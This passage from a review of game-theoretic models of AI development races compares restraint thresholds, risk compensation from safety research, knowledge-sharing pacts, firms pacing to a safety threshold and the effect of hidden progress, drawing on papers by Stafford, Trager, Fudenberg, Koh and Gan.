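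The size of the reduction depends on enmity (e). In the formula for states that know nothing, safety is proportional to γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), as long as safety stays below 1. At e = 0.2, the value for complete enemies with C = 4, equal weights (γ = 0.5) reduce safety by only 10%, because states that fear disaster far more than defeat want to be safe even when they lose.

As in the binary game, restraint is easier if both states finish their systems and the failures are independent. Each state's precautions then protect it whether it wins or loses. For equal states, the same derivation gives a restraint threshold of W/(4σ) + W/2 − 1. When σ = 0.1 and W = 1, this threshold is 2 instead of 4. The results differ because this version adds the loser's danger to the winner's, whereas the weights divide a fixed total between them.

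### The price of safety

In these models, any gain in safety means an equal loss of speed, but technical research could change that trade-off. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a model by Robert Trager and colleagues, describes a breakthrough that makes AI easier to align but leaves deployed systems just as risky, because companies use it to build more capable systems at the old level of risk. Economists call this risk compensation.

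The continuous moratorium game can reproduce this result exactly. Suppose that a discovery gives both states 0.1 of safety without slowing them down, while each further unit of safety slows them as much as before. Neither state gains on the other, and the tradeoff between further safety and speed is the same, so equilibrium safety does not change. At C = 1.59 both still choose 0.52 and use the whole benefit to go faster. The discovery reduces risk only if it provides more than 0.52 of safety by itself, because the states then have no precautions left to give up. Modeling Cooperation likewise finds that safety improvements are most reliable when companies are already operating at the limit of performance.

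A discovery that reduces the speed lost to every unit of safety works much better. If it halves that loss, equilibrium safety doubles, up to the maximum of 1, and the restraint threshold for equal states falls from 4 to 1.5. In a race between close rivals, it therefore matters whether safety research makes systems somewhat safer to begin with or reduces the speed lost to the last few precautions.

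In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), the price of safety varies with performance. Companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so one with twice its rival's performance wins two times in three. A lead is therefore much less decisive than in a contest that the higher score always wins. Each company loses d if there is a disaster, and in the main version of the model any company can cause one.

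Safety in their model is the odds that a company avoids disaster. No finite amount of computing power makes those odds infinite, so some risk always remains, however much companies fear disaster. A larger d only gives them a stronger reason to spend on safety. The other models have a sharp restraint threshold partly because a developer in them can remove all risk at a finite cost.

Jensen and colleagues solve for the equilibria numerically and find that more expensive computing power makes identical companies safer only if the difficulty of securing a system rises steeply enough with its performance. If performance and safety respond equally to extra computing power, a 1% rise in performance must reduce the odds of safety by more than 1%. Otherwise, when companies have less computing power, they cut safety more than they slow down. Limits on AI chips could therefore raise or lower risk, depending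 on how strongly performance reduces safety, which nobody has measured well.

Subsidies show a similar reversal. A small subsidy to one company can increase the probability of disaster, while a very large one brings it close to zero because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised company is free to be careful. Favouring the more cautious company, meaning the one that believes safety is more expensive to achieve, also often backfires unless it is much more cautious than its rivals.

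## Deploying now or waiting for a safer version

A developer that doesn't yet know how to make a system safe may learn how if it waits. Models in which each side chooses its level of safety only once leave this out. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that race to use a dangerous new technology while still learning to understand it. Restraint in this model means that neither state deploys anything until one of them has mastered the technology.

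### Knowledge and deployment

Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, and both states can see both levels. In every period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology and, if so, which version. If the race is still open afterwards, each state below level 3 has the same fixed chance of moving up a level.

A state at level 1 can wait or deploy the only version it can build. At level 2 it can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy a stronger and riskier one. The weaker version performs as well as the level 1 version but is less dangerous. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it can deploy without risk and win. When both states deploy, the one with the stronger version goes first. If their versions are equally strong, a coin toss decides who goes first.

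Stafford and colleagues give a Cold War example of the choice between performance and safety. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, although he knew this raised the risk of an accidental war.

A deployment below level 3 can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing, in which case the race goes on. If there is a disaster, both states get −1. If one state wins, it gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity and lies between 0 and 1, so disaster is always worse than defeat. If nobody ever wins, each state gets −q, with q smaller than e.

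### When waiting is an equilibrium

Let f be the chance that one deployment ends the race, whether by victory or by disaster, and let r be the chance that it causes a disaster. Let ℓ be a state's chance of losing if both states wait. Waiting is then worth −eℓ. A single deployment is worth −r − (1 − f)eℓ, because if it achieves nothing the state is back where it started. Waiting is at least as good when

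r/f ≥ eℓ.

The left side is the share of decisive deployments that end in disaster. The restraint threshold is the same as in the basic game, except that victory and disaster are both measured relative to what a state can expect if it waits. The table assumes that knowledge grows slowly.

| Position | Chance of losing if both wait | Disaster share needed for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Leader (level 2 against 1) | 25% | e/4 |
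| Tied at level 2 | 50% | e/2 |
| Laggard (level 1 against 2) | 75% | 3e/4 |

A laggard needs the most fear of loss of control to keep waiting, because it will probably lose if it waits. Roussel and colleagues also found a higher threshold for the laggard in their moratorium model. But here the laggard's only version is riskier than the leader's weaker version, so the laggard has a reason to hold back.

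Every version a state could deploy has to meet the condition. Stafford and colleagues show that, if the weaker version carries little risk and the stronger one a moderate amount, it is enough to check the tied states' weaker version. Nobody deploys early if ef ≤ 2r for that version, a rearrangement of the table's middle row.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and deploying the weaker version ends the race 40% of the time. If we ignore the stronger version, mutual waiting is an equilibrium for two tied states when each deployment carries at least a 10% risk of disaster. If each state has a 25% chance of advancing per period, mutual deployment is also an equilibrium until the risk reaches about 20%. Between 10% and about 20%, the states are in an assurance game.

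When the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report only the safest, so their results describe races in which the rivals coordinate. They note that the safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when each state will hold back only if it expects the other to do so.

### The hostile laggard

Being behind can make a state reckless. In one case, a laggard's deployment has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. If a level 2 state deploys the weaker version, it has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster. If it deploys the stronger version, the race ends a quarter of the time, with an 11% chance of disaster. Knowledge has a 1% chance of advancing each period. Most of these values come from one of the paper's charts, and the risks follow from solving the model for its safest equilibrium.

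| Enmity | What happens while one state leads | Risk of disaster with a leader and a laggard | Risk of disaster if the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Neither deploys | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Both deploy | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard deploys now instead of waiting for a safer version, which raises its chance of winning from about 3% to 11% and the chance of disaster from 7% to 41%. This is still the better choice by its own values, because it would almost certainly lose by waiting and considers disaster only slightly worse than losing. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance with a 1% risk instead of 11%, and the total danger falls sharply.

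A laggard whose rival is already deploying is almost certain to lose, so its threshold is close to the enmity level, e. In this example, about 79% of its decisive deployments end in disaster, so it waits if enmity is below about 0.79. A weaker laggard, with a 0.5% chance of winning with one deployment instead of 3%, waits even at an enmity of 0.9.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, whether a close race is safer than an unequal one depends on the laggard. A hostile and fairly capable laggard cuts corners on safety while it is behind, so risk falls when it catches up. A weak or less hostile laggard waits until it has a version worth deploying, so risk rises when it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar recklessness among people who fell behind in a race game.

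The leader has its own reason to hurry if it expects a reckless laggard to cause a disaster, because winning quickly would end the race before that happens. That reason disappears if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, but Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold in that case. The results also hold when more rivals are added and broadly hold when the perfectly safe level 3 is removed.

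How worrying this is depends on enmity, e. If loss of control would mean extinction, few governments would consider defeat 90% as bad, and at lower enmity the laggard cuts corners only if its version is much less dangerous than the one in the example. The example of a hostile laggard fits better when a government expects to survive the disaster, or expects defeat to destroy it.

Stafford and colleagues think it may be more effective for an outside power to reduce enmity between the rivals, which never increases the lowest achievable risk in their model. They are wary of helping the laggard catch up, or helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up.

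### When safer technology raises the risk

For the two tied states with an enmity of 0.5, the threshold was a 10% risk of disaster per deployment. If the risk is 10.5%, both can wait until one of them masters the technology, and no disaster happens. If researchers then cut the risk to 9.5%, waiting is no longer an equilibrium. Both states deploy, repeatedly if necessary, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from zero to 19%. Researchers would have to cut the risk per deployment to about 2.5% to bring the chance of disaster down to 5%.

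In the continuous moratorium game, risk compensation could at most cancel the benefit of a discovery. Here it can outweigh that benefit, because a state that stops waiting goes from no risk to substantial risk in a single step.

Stafford and colleagues show the same effect in a race with a leader and a laggard. In one example, they set enmity at 0.3 and the risk from the weaker version at 5%, and vary the risk of deploying the most powerful version a state can build. Their chart shows behaviour changing when that risk is about 17% and about 20%. The figures below come from solving the model on either side of those points.

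| Risk of deploying the most powerful version | What happens while one state leads | Risk of disaster with a leader and a laggard | Risk of disaster if the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Neither deploys | 3.7% | 8.7% |
| 19% | The leader deploys the weaker version | 9.6% | 20% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful versions | 17% | 17% |

A safety improvement that cuts the risk of one deployment from 25% to 16% therefore raises the danger of the whole race from 3.7% to 17%. Further improvements reduce that danger, because both states are already deploying their most powerful versions. But even if those versions became as safe as the weaker one, the danger would still be about 5%.

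More hostile rivals, with an enmity of 0.6, already deploy their most powerful versions when the risk is 25%, so cutting the risk to 19% lowers the danger of the race from 27% to 20%. Small safety improvements are therefore most likely to increase the danger when the rivals are cautious to begin with. Even so, the more hostile pair faces greater danger than the cautious pair at both levels of risk.

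Trager and Dafoe also worked on the model behind Modeling Cooperation's web app, but the app's announcement describes a net increase in risk as an edge case that is highly unlikely in practice. According to the announcement, an increase requires both a safety improvement that applies at every level of performance and a particular formula for choosing the winner. That objection is weaker when a government faces a yes-or-no decision. Major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons because they fear terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement might persuade them to go ahead. The size of the jumps is harder to believe, since a state in the model has at most two versions to choose from.

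Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the risk substantially. They also suggest making less powerful versions safer, so that states use those instead of the most powerful ones. This works only if states would otherwise deploy the powerful version. In the example of the tied states, making the weaker version safer ended their restraint.

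Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), it finds that perpetual racing can be sustained when risk is low but not when it is high.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A laggard might also agree to stay out of the race if the leader gave it something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the leader shares knowledge with the laggard. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

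Two states choose in each period whether to pay for AI research. Discoveries come by chance and bring everyday benefits, and any new discovery by the more advanced state may be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap constant. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard receives a growing stock of tested knowledge. Fewer accidents happen because only one state is experimenting. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to acting without one, which usually means a race.

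Under this pact, only the laggard holds back while the leader keeps going. The pact reduces accidents on the way to transformative AI, but the model assumes that transformative AI itself is safe, so it leaves out the risk that the winner loses control of its AI. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a total ban on research may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

When everyday discoveries are worth little, a state that is far enough behind stays out of the race, with or without a pact. When they are worth more, it keeps researching however far behind it is, and the size of the gap becomes decisive. In one of the paper's examples, each state has a 40% chance of a discovery per period, and each advance at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Winning has a payoff of 1 per period and losing has a payoff of −4. The chances of winning below are calculated from these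 figures.

| Laggard's gap, in discoveries | Its chance of winning an open race | Does the pact hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | No, the laggard prefers to race |
| 2 | 24% | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | No, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries |

A laggard close behind the leader would refuse the pact, because its chance of winning is too good to give up. If the laggard is far behind, the leader would not pay it to accept, because it poses too little threat. Higher stakes can help by making the leader willing to pay a more distant rival. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never offer it.

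Paying the laggard money often works less well than sharing knowledge. As the leader advances, the gap widens until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, so the arrangement in *The IAEA Solution* can work where a promise of payment would not be credible.

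Some pacts also hold when monitoring is poor. Even if the laggard can research in secret, it may not benefit from doing so when the breakthrough is far off or an accident would do great harm. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one on a fixed schedule. But an unlucky leader may have nothing to share when the time comes, and the laggard can't tell whether it is cheating.

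A leader may also share knowledge without asking for anything in return. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of early permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their historical case. At first, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. States without them objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots, and American intelligence had judged several of these states capable of building a bomb within a decade. The final text promised non-nuclear states access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

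The case only partly supports the model. Security guarantees also persuaded states to give up the bomb, and one historian whom Stafford and Trager cite denies that the United States meant the treaty as a trade of technology for restraint. Some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though one of these also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. The leaders also offered to share civilian technology after they had won the race to the bomb, whereas in the model the leader has to share during the race.

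## Choosing development speed at every moment

Companies that develop AI can speed up or slow down from month to month and respond to what a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in September 2026, the month Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier". They ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Restraint here means pacing, or developing only as fast as safety allows.

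### Speed, safety and profit

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold is the most capability people can handle without danger, given the state of alignment research and the readiness of institutions. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1, so a firm that stays at full speed eventually exceeds it.

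The more capable firm sets the frontier. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, both firms face a hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time) that stays level or rises as the gap widens. If the firms pause, the risk continues until safety catches up with the systems already built. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

If the firms' capabilities are A₁ and A₂, the first firm's profit per unit of time is

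exp(αA₁ − βA₂).

Each firm's profit therefore grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so equal progress by both firms raises both profits. They also assume that development costs nothing and that firms discount future profits at a rate r greater than α − β.

Racing means full speed in every situation. Under pacing, a firm's speed depends on its position. Two firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold both move at speed g, so they never face any risk. A firm that falls behind races to catch up. A firm that is ahead does whatever is best for it against a pursuing rival, which may be to slow down and let the rival catch up, or to race ahead permanently.

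The hazard may rise as a race runs further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which a joint race starting from the safety threshold would be worth as much to each firm as it is with the changing hazard. It is an average of the hazards along the race, weighted toward the early ones because firms discount later profits and may not survive to earn them.

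The main example below uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, a firm at full speed raises its own profit at 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 10% a year, and both discount the future at 30% a year. If the hazard starts at zero and joint racing raises it by 3.2 percentage points a year, the effective hazard is 0.9, or 9% a year, which the race reaches after 2.8 years. From here on, figures not credited to Fudenberg and Koh are calculated from their formulas.

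### The two cutoffs

The main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 (5% a year) | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 (5% to 10% a year) | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 (10% a year) | No | Yes |

The equilibria in the theorem are Markov perfect. Each firm's speed depends only on the two capabilities and the safety threshold, and its plan must be the best available from every possible position, including those the firms never reach. Below the first cutoff, no such equilibrium has two firms pacing forever when they start tied at the safety threshold. Above the second, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not, though the theorem does not rule out a third pattern.

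The first cutoff is the restraint threshold and the second is the racing threshold. Between these thresholds, the firms are in an assurance game. At an effective hazard of 9% a year, both would earn more by pacing. If they race instead and the hazard is constant, they have a 59% chance of disaster within ten years.

The first cutoff is a hazard of 0.5, below which a firm gains by abandoning joint pacing and racing forever. The worst its rival can do in reply is race too, so the firm gets at least the value of a joint race. Profits grow at α − β = 1 in a joint race and at g(α − β) = 0.5 under joint pacing, and the extra growth of 0.5 outweighs any hazard below 0.5. Above the cutoff, the rival can deter a breach by racing whenever it is behind. It sees the breach at once, so the firm that broke away never gains a lead and ends up in a joint race worth less than pacing.

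The second cutoff comes from the opposite move, slowing down when both firms are racing. A firm that is ahead and level with the safety threshold could keep pace with safety for a while and then resume racing. By slowing down, it gives up (1 − g)α = 1 in growth but avoids the hazard, so it gains if the hazard is above 1, even if its rival never slows down.

Only a leader has this option. If two racing firms are exactly level, a firm that slows down alone falls behind and is in as much danger as before, because its rival now sets the frontier. In the basic game, this made mutual racing stable at every risk short of certainty when a second builder added no danger. It does not have that effect here, because the race continues after the slowdown. The rival now leads, and above the second cutoff a leader would rather slow down than race, so the rival's plan to race forever is not credible.

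### What a slowdown earns

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.2, and its rival is at 0.1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the cutoffs. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, or two years. Payoffs are in units of the leader's initial profit.

| The leader | The rival after catching up | Leader's payoff |
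|---|---|---|
| Races | Never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Slows down | Keeps racing, so the leader races again | 0.3396 |
| Slows down | Paces, and so does the leader | 0.370 |

In both of the last two rows, the leader gives up the same lead and avoids the same two years of risk, so whether it gains or loses depends on what its rival does afterwards. If the leader doesn't know what the rival will do, it should slow down when it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will pace. At a constant hazard of 0.8, the threshold is 46%.

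This is why two equilibria persist even though speed is continuous. The continuous moratorium game had a single equilibrium, and a state that feared disaster enough gained by taking slightly more care even if its rival did not follow. Here, a small slowdown is no easier to justify than a large one. At a hazard of 0.9, the leader gives up growth of 1 and avoids a hazard of 0.9 for each moment of slowing, so even a small slowdown leaves it slightly worse off. Slowing benefits the leader only as a first step towards joint pacing, which depends on the rival.

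Fudenberg and Koh point out that the follower has a reason to race while the leader waits, because the longer the follower takes to catch up, the less attractive waiting becomes for the leader.

Even when pacing is an equilibrium, the firms may not pace. A leader may have too much to give up, or both firms may already be too far beyond the safety threshold to wait for it. The table assumes a constant hazard above the threshold.

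| Hazard | Largest lead a firm on the threshold will give up | Longest wait for safety that two level firms will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | 5 months | 4 months |
| 9% a year | 2.9 years | 15 months |
| 12% a year | Any lead | 22 months |

The leads are measured in time at full speed, so a rival takes twice as long to close them. At a feared hazard of 9% a year, two level firms that would have to pause for more than 15 months race forever, even though both would have paced had they stopped at the threshold. They race because during a pause they would earn no growth and still run the risk from their existing systems. The 5% restraint threshold therefore applies to firms that have not yet outrun safety, while those that have may need to fear a much higher hazard before they will pause.

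A third outcome is possible if the hazard rises with distance instead of staying constant. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader first races a little further past safety, taking some extra risk to keep its advantage. It then pauses until its rival catches up and safety arrives, so the rivals end up pacing.

### Safety progress, patience and rivalry

Faster safety progress lets pacing firms grow faster, so racing adds less to their growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall from 5% and 10% a year to 4% and 8%. At a constant hazard of 9% a year, racing is an equilibrium when g is 0.5 but not when it is 0.6.

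The effect is weaker if the hazard rises with distance, because faster safety progress then also makes a race less dangerous by slowing the rate at which it pulls away from safety. In the example with an effective hazard of 9%, raising g to 0.6 lowers the effective hazard to 7.7%, which is still just below the new racing threshold of 8%. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the growth effect is at least as large as the risk effect, so faster safety progress never favours racing, but it may not be enough to end a race. Even if safety advanced almost as fast as the firms could, mutual racing would remain an equilibrium as long as each year of full-speed development beyond the safety threshold added less than 4 percentage points to the annual hazard.

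A patient firm gives more weight to the dangers that come late in a race, so its effective hazard is higher. The table keeps the same rising hazard and changes only the discount rate.

| Discount rate | Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 11.2% a year | Pacing |
| 30% a year | 9.0% a year | Pacing and racing |
| 70% a year | 4.7% a year | Racing |

The cutoffs are 5% and 10% in every row and the technology is equally dangerous in all three cases, yet the outcome ranges from one extreme to the other. Patience has no such effect if the hazard jumps to a constant level as soon as the frontier passes the threshold, because later dangers are then no worse than early ones.

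Stronger rivalry (a higher β) lowers the first cutoff but not the second. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, the first cutoff falls from 5% to 2.5% a year, because a firm that breaks a joint pace ends up in a joint race, which is worth less the more each firm's progress hurts the other. The second cutoff stays at 10% because it applies to a leader whose rival races at full speed regardless, so the rival does the same damage whether the leader races or paces. Racing and pacing are therefore both equilibria over a range of width (1 − g)β. With a rising hazard, the effective hazard also falls, from 9.0% to 8.1% in the main example, because later and more dangerous years count for less when joint racing brings less growth.

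The fear of losing had a similar effect in the basic game, where a large loss for the loser supported restraint if rivals could detect a breach early. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms detect a breach immediately, which is a lot to assume of companies that keep their best models private.

### Hidden progress

To study secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm keeps each new model internal for a fixed time, the deployment lag, before releasing it. Until release, the rival can't see the model, and the model brings in no profit and creates no risk. A firm that abandons restraint can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. The lead is permanent because both firms race from then on.

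Below the first cutoff, pacing cannot be sustained at any lag. Between the two cutoffs, with the hazard bounded below (1 − g)α, pacing can be sustained if the lag is short enough. Above the second, it can be sustained at any lag, because a firm would not gain by leaving the safety threshold even if its rival never responded.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
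| 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% a year | 5 months |
| 6% a year | 10 months |
| 7% a year | 2.0 years |
| 9% a year | 6.1 years |

Secrecy does the most harm just above the restraint threshold, where a half-year lag can decide whether pacing holds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator working inside the company. The evaluator would shorten the lag but would not help if the firms feared a hazard below 5%.

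The companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from further development, the race goes only a limited distance. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, endless racing can sustain itself, and disaster is then certain. If detection is fast but imperfect, every race ends under suitable conditions, though somewhat late, because each firm wants to see its rival stop first.

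Comparing the two models shows that restraint is easier to sustain when rivals can resume development. A firm whose rival has stopped for good has nothing to fear from that rival. With a constant hazard, it keeps developing alone if the hazard is below α, or 20% a year in the example. When a rival can resume and safety hardly advances, the restraint threshold is only α − β, or 10%. An agreement to dismantle research teams could therefore require twice the feared hazard that an agreement to pause them would, even though dismantling looks like the stronger commitment.

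### Threats and turn-taking

Firms can also base their speed on the whole history of the race. In the RAND model's grim trigger, for example, they threaten to race forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as a joint race at every point along the way. With the profits used here, this condition gives the first cutoff again. The threat does not lower the cutoff because pacing already includes an immediate response to a breach.

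Below the first cutoff, they prove a stronger result for firms that discount heavily enough that r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 in the example. Every equilibrium that starts from a tie on the safety threshold is then a perpetual joint race, whatever threats or promises the firms make. The example, with r = 3, does not meet this condition, so some more elaborate form of restraint may still be possible there.

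Very patient firms can each earn more in total by taking turns to develop at full speed while the other waits than by pacing themselves to the safety threshold. This requires r plus a constant hazard to be less than α. The firms earn the extra profit by accepting risk that pacing would have avoided.

### Known danger and safety from outside

Both firms know exactly how large the hazard is and where the safety threshold lies, so they agree on both. If they disagreed about the hazard, one firm whose estimate fell below its restraint threshold would be enough to draw the other into a race, as in the basic game when a second builder adds no risk. If they disagreed about the safety threshold, each could also see the other's idea of pacing as a breach.

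In the model, safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. In reality, much of the research comes from the firms, and nobody knows how much protection it provides. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. In his scenario, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger of a given system every 2.9 months. If the research were less than 57% as productive as that, no policy could keep the monthly risk under his ceiling without delaying development by more than a year. These figures rest on one group's judgments, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in such terms.

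This matters because both cutoffs are proportional to 1 − g. If safety moves at a fifth of full speed instead of half, they rise from 5% and 10% a year to 8% and 16%. Firms that could speed safety up would have a reason to do so, since pacing would then earn them more, but each would prefer that the other bear the cost. Slower development can also be dangerous if it produces little knowledge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three laboratories, includes a case in which all the risk comes from having powerful systems in use, so slowing down only prolongs the exposure. Fudenberg and Koh avoid this problem for firms that pace on the threshold by assuming that the hazard there is zero.

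The cutoffs also rise with the value of a firm's own progress to it, so rapid commercial growth makes restraint much harder to sustain. If full-speed development doubled a firm's profit every year and its rival's progress took away half of that growth, the cutoffs would be about 17% and 35% a year instead of 5% and 10%. The 5% in the example is therefore not an estimate for the AI industry. With growth this fast, the discount rate would also have to exceed 35% a year, because otherwise the value of profits from a safe joint race would be infinite.

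Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments do not maximise profit, but α and β could stand for what each gains from its own capability and loses from its rival's. Between military rivals, β might be almost as large as α, since each side's gain in security is largely the other's loss. The first cutoff would then be close to zero and the second would not change. Pacing could hold at almost any hazard if each government saw the other's progress at once, but racing would be as hard to escape as before.

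The last assumption is that firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted losses to society. In the example, a firm that paces forever is worth four years of its current profit, so it loses that much in a disaster. The next table shows the effect of adding a further loss under a constant hazard, measured in years of the firm's profit at the time of the disaster.

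| Further loss from disaster | Joint pacing beats joint racing above | A leader slows down alone above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% a year | 10% a year |
| 4 years of profit | 2.5% a year | 4.5% a year |
| 36 years of profit | 0.5% a year | 0.8% a year |

A firm that considers disaster ten times as bad as going out of business would therefore prefer joint pacing even when the hazard is a tenth of the original.

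## Decision-makers who count only part of the shared loss

An AI disaster that destroys one company's future profits also destroys its competitors' profits, but the company has no commercial reason to count their loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by Li Gan, calculates how much this omission speeds up AI laboratories' development and how much competition to lead speeds it up. Restraint here means developing AI at the pace that would serve the laboratories best if one rule bound them all.

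The main version of the model has three labs. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps to that share throughout a takeoff period, which runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab also uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and sells the rest to customers.

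A disaster at any lab destroys all three businesses. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business of equal value, and one lab also wins a prize worth as much as the three businesses combined. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it.

### The value of a month of delay

Delay gives safety research more time, and in the model an extra year cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64%. But delay also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. The value of a month is how much another month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole takeoff period) after counting both effects. A value of 1% means a reduction of 0.01.

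When labs use half their computing power for capability research, the extra safety knowledge from a month's delay is worth about 10.8%, but the longer exposure subtracts about 2.6%, so the month is worth a little over 8%. This value falls as the labs slow down, because less danger is left to remove. It is 6.8% when capability research uses 25% of computing power, 5.0% when it uses 11%, and only 0.25% when it uses 0.06%.

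A large cut in research causes a fairly short delay. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 22. The delay is short because computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches the later stages.

### The racing hurdle

Suppose that all three labs spend 50% on research, where a month's delay by all of them is worth 8.25%, and that one lab considers finishing a month later on its own. Its system accounts for a third of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers the total by only 2.75%. The lab loses 0.25% of the value of its profits by waiting another month for them, and another 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize falls by about 1.7 percentage points. These losses add up to 2.75%, the same as the gain, so the lab has no reason to slow down.

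If all three labs finished a month later, the hazard would fall by the full 8.25% and no lab's chance of winning would change. Each lab would lose only the 0.25% from waiting. All three would be much better off, even though none would choose to delay alone.

With N labs, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, and a contest of strength κ, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the month is worth at least

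Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

This is the racing hurdle. Discounting contributes r, or 0.25%. The hazard externality, the loss that a lab's speed imposes on other labs and that the lab does not count, contributes (N − 1)r, or 0.50%. The contest for the prize contributes the remaining 7.5%. Its strength of 0.075 means a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

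The next table shows the effect of removing the contest and the externality, first separately and then together. The 37 months in the second row follow from the paper's formula for the length of the takeoff period.

| What decides the pace | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, externality and contest (the race) | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
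| Discounting and contest | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Discounting and externality | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Discounting alone (the common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research while computing power accumulates. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7% and the chance of disaster would still be 47%. The rule also serves only the labs' joint commercial interest. It leaves out what customers gain from better AI and what everyone else would lose in a disaster, so it may not be best for society.

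### How much of the speed comes from the contest

The contest's share of the added risk depends on which force one removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the fall to its level under the common rule. Removing the externality first cuts it to 33%, which leaves 39% of the fall attributable to the contest. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

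The order matters because the contest between labs and their partial counting of the loss multiply each other's effect. A lab gains 2.75% by arriving a month earlier, mostly because of the contest. Since it counts only a third of the loss its speed causes, it behaves as if that gain were three times as large. Neither effect alone would bring the labs close to a 50% research share.

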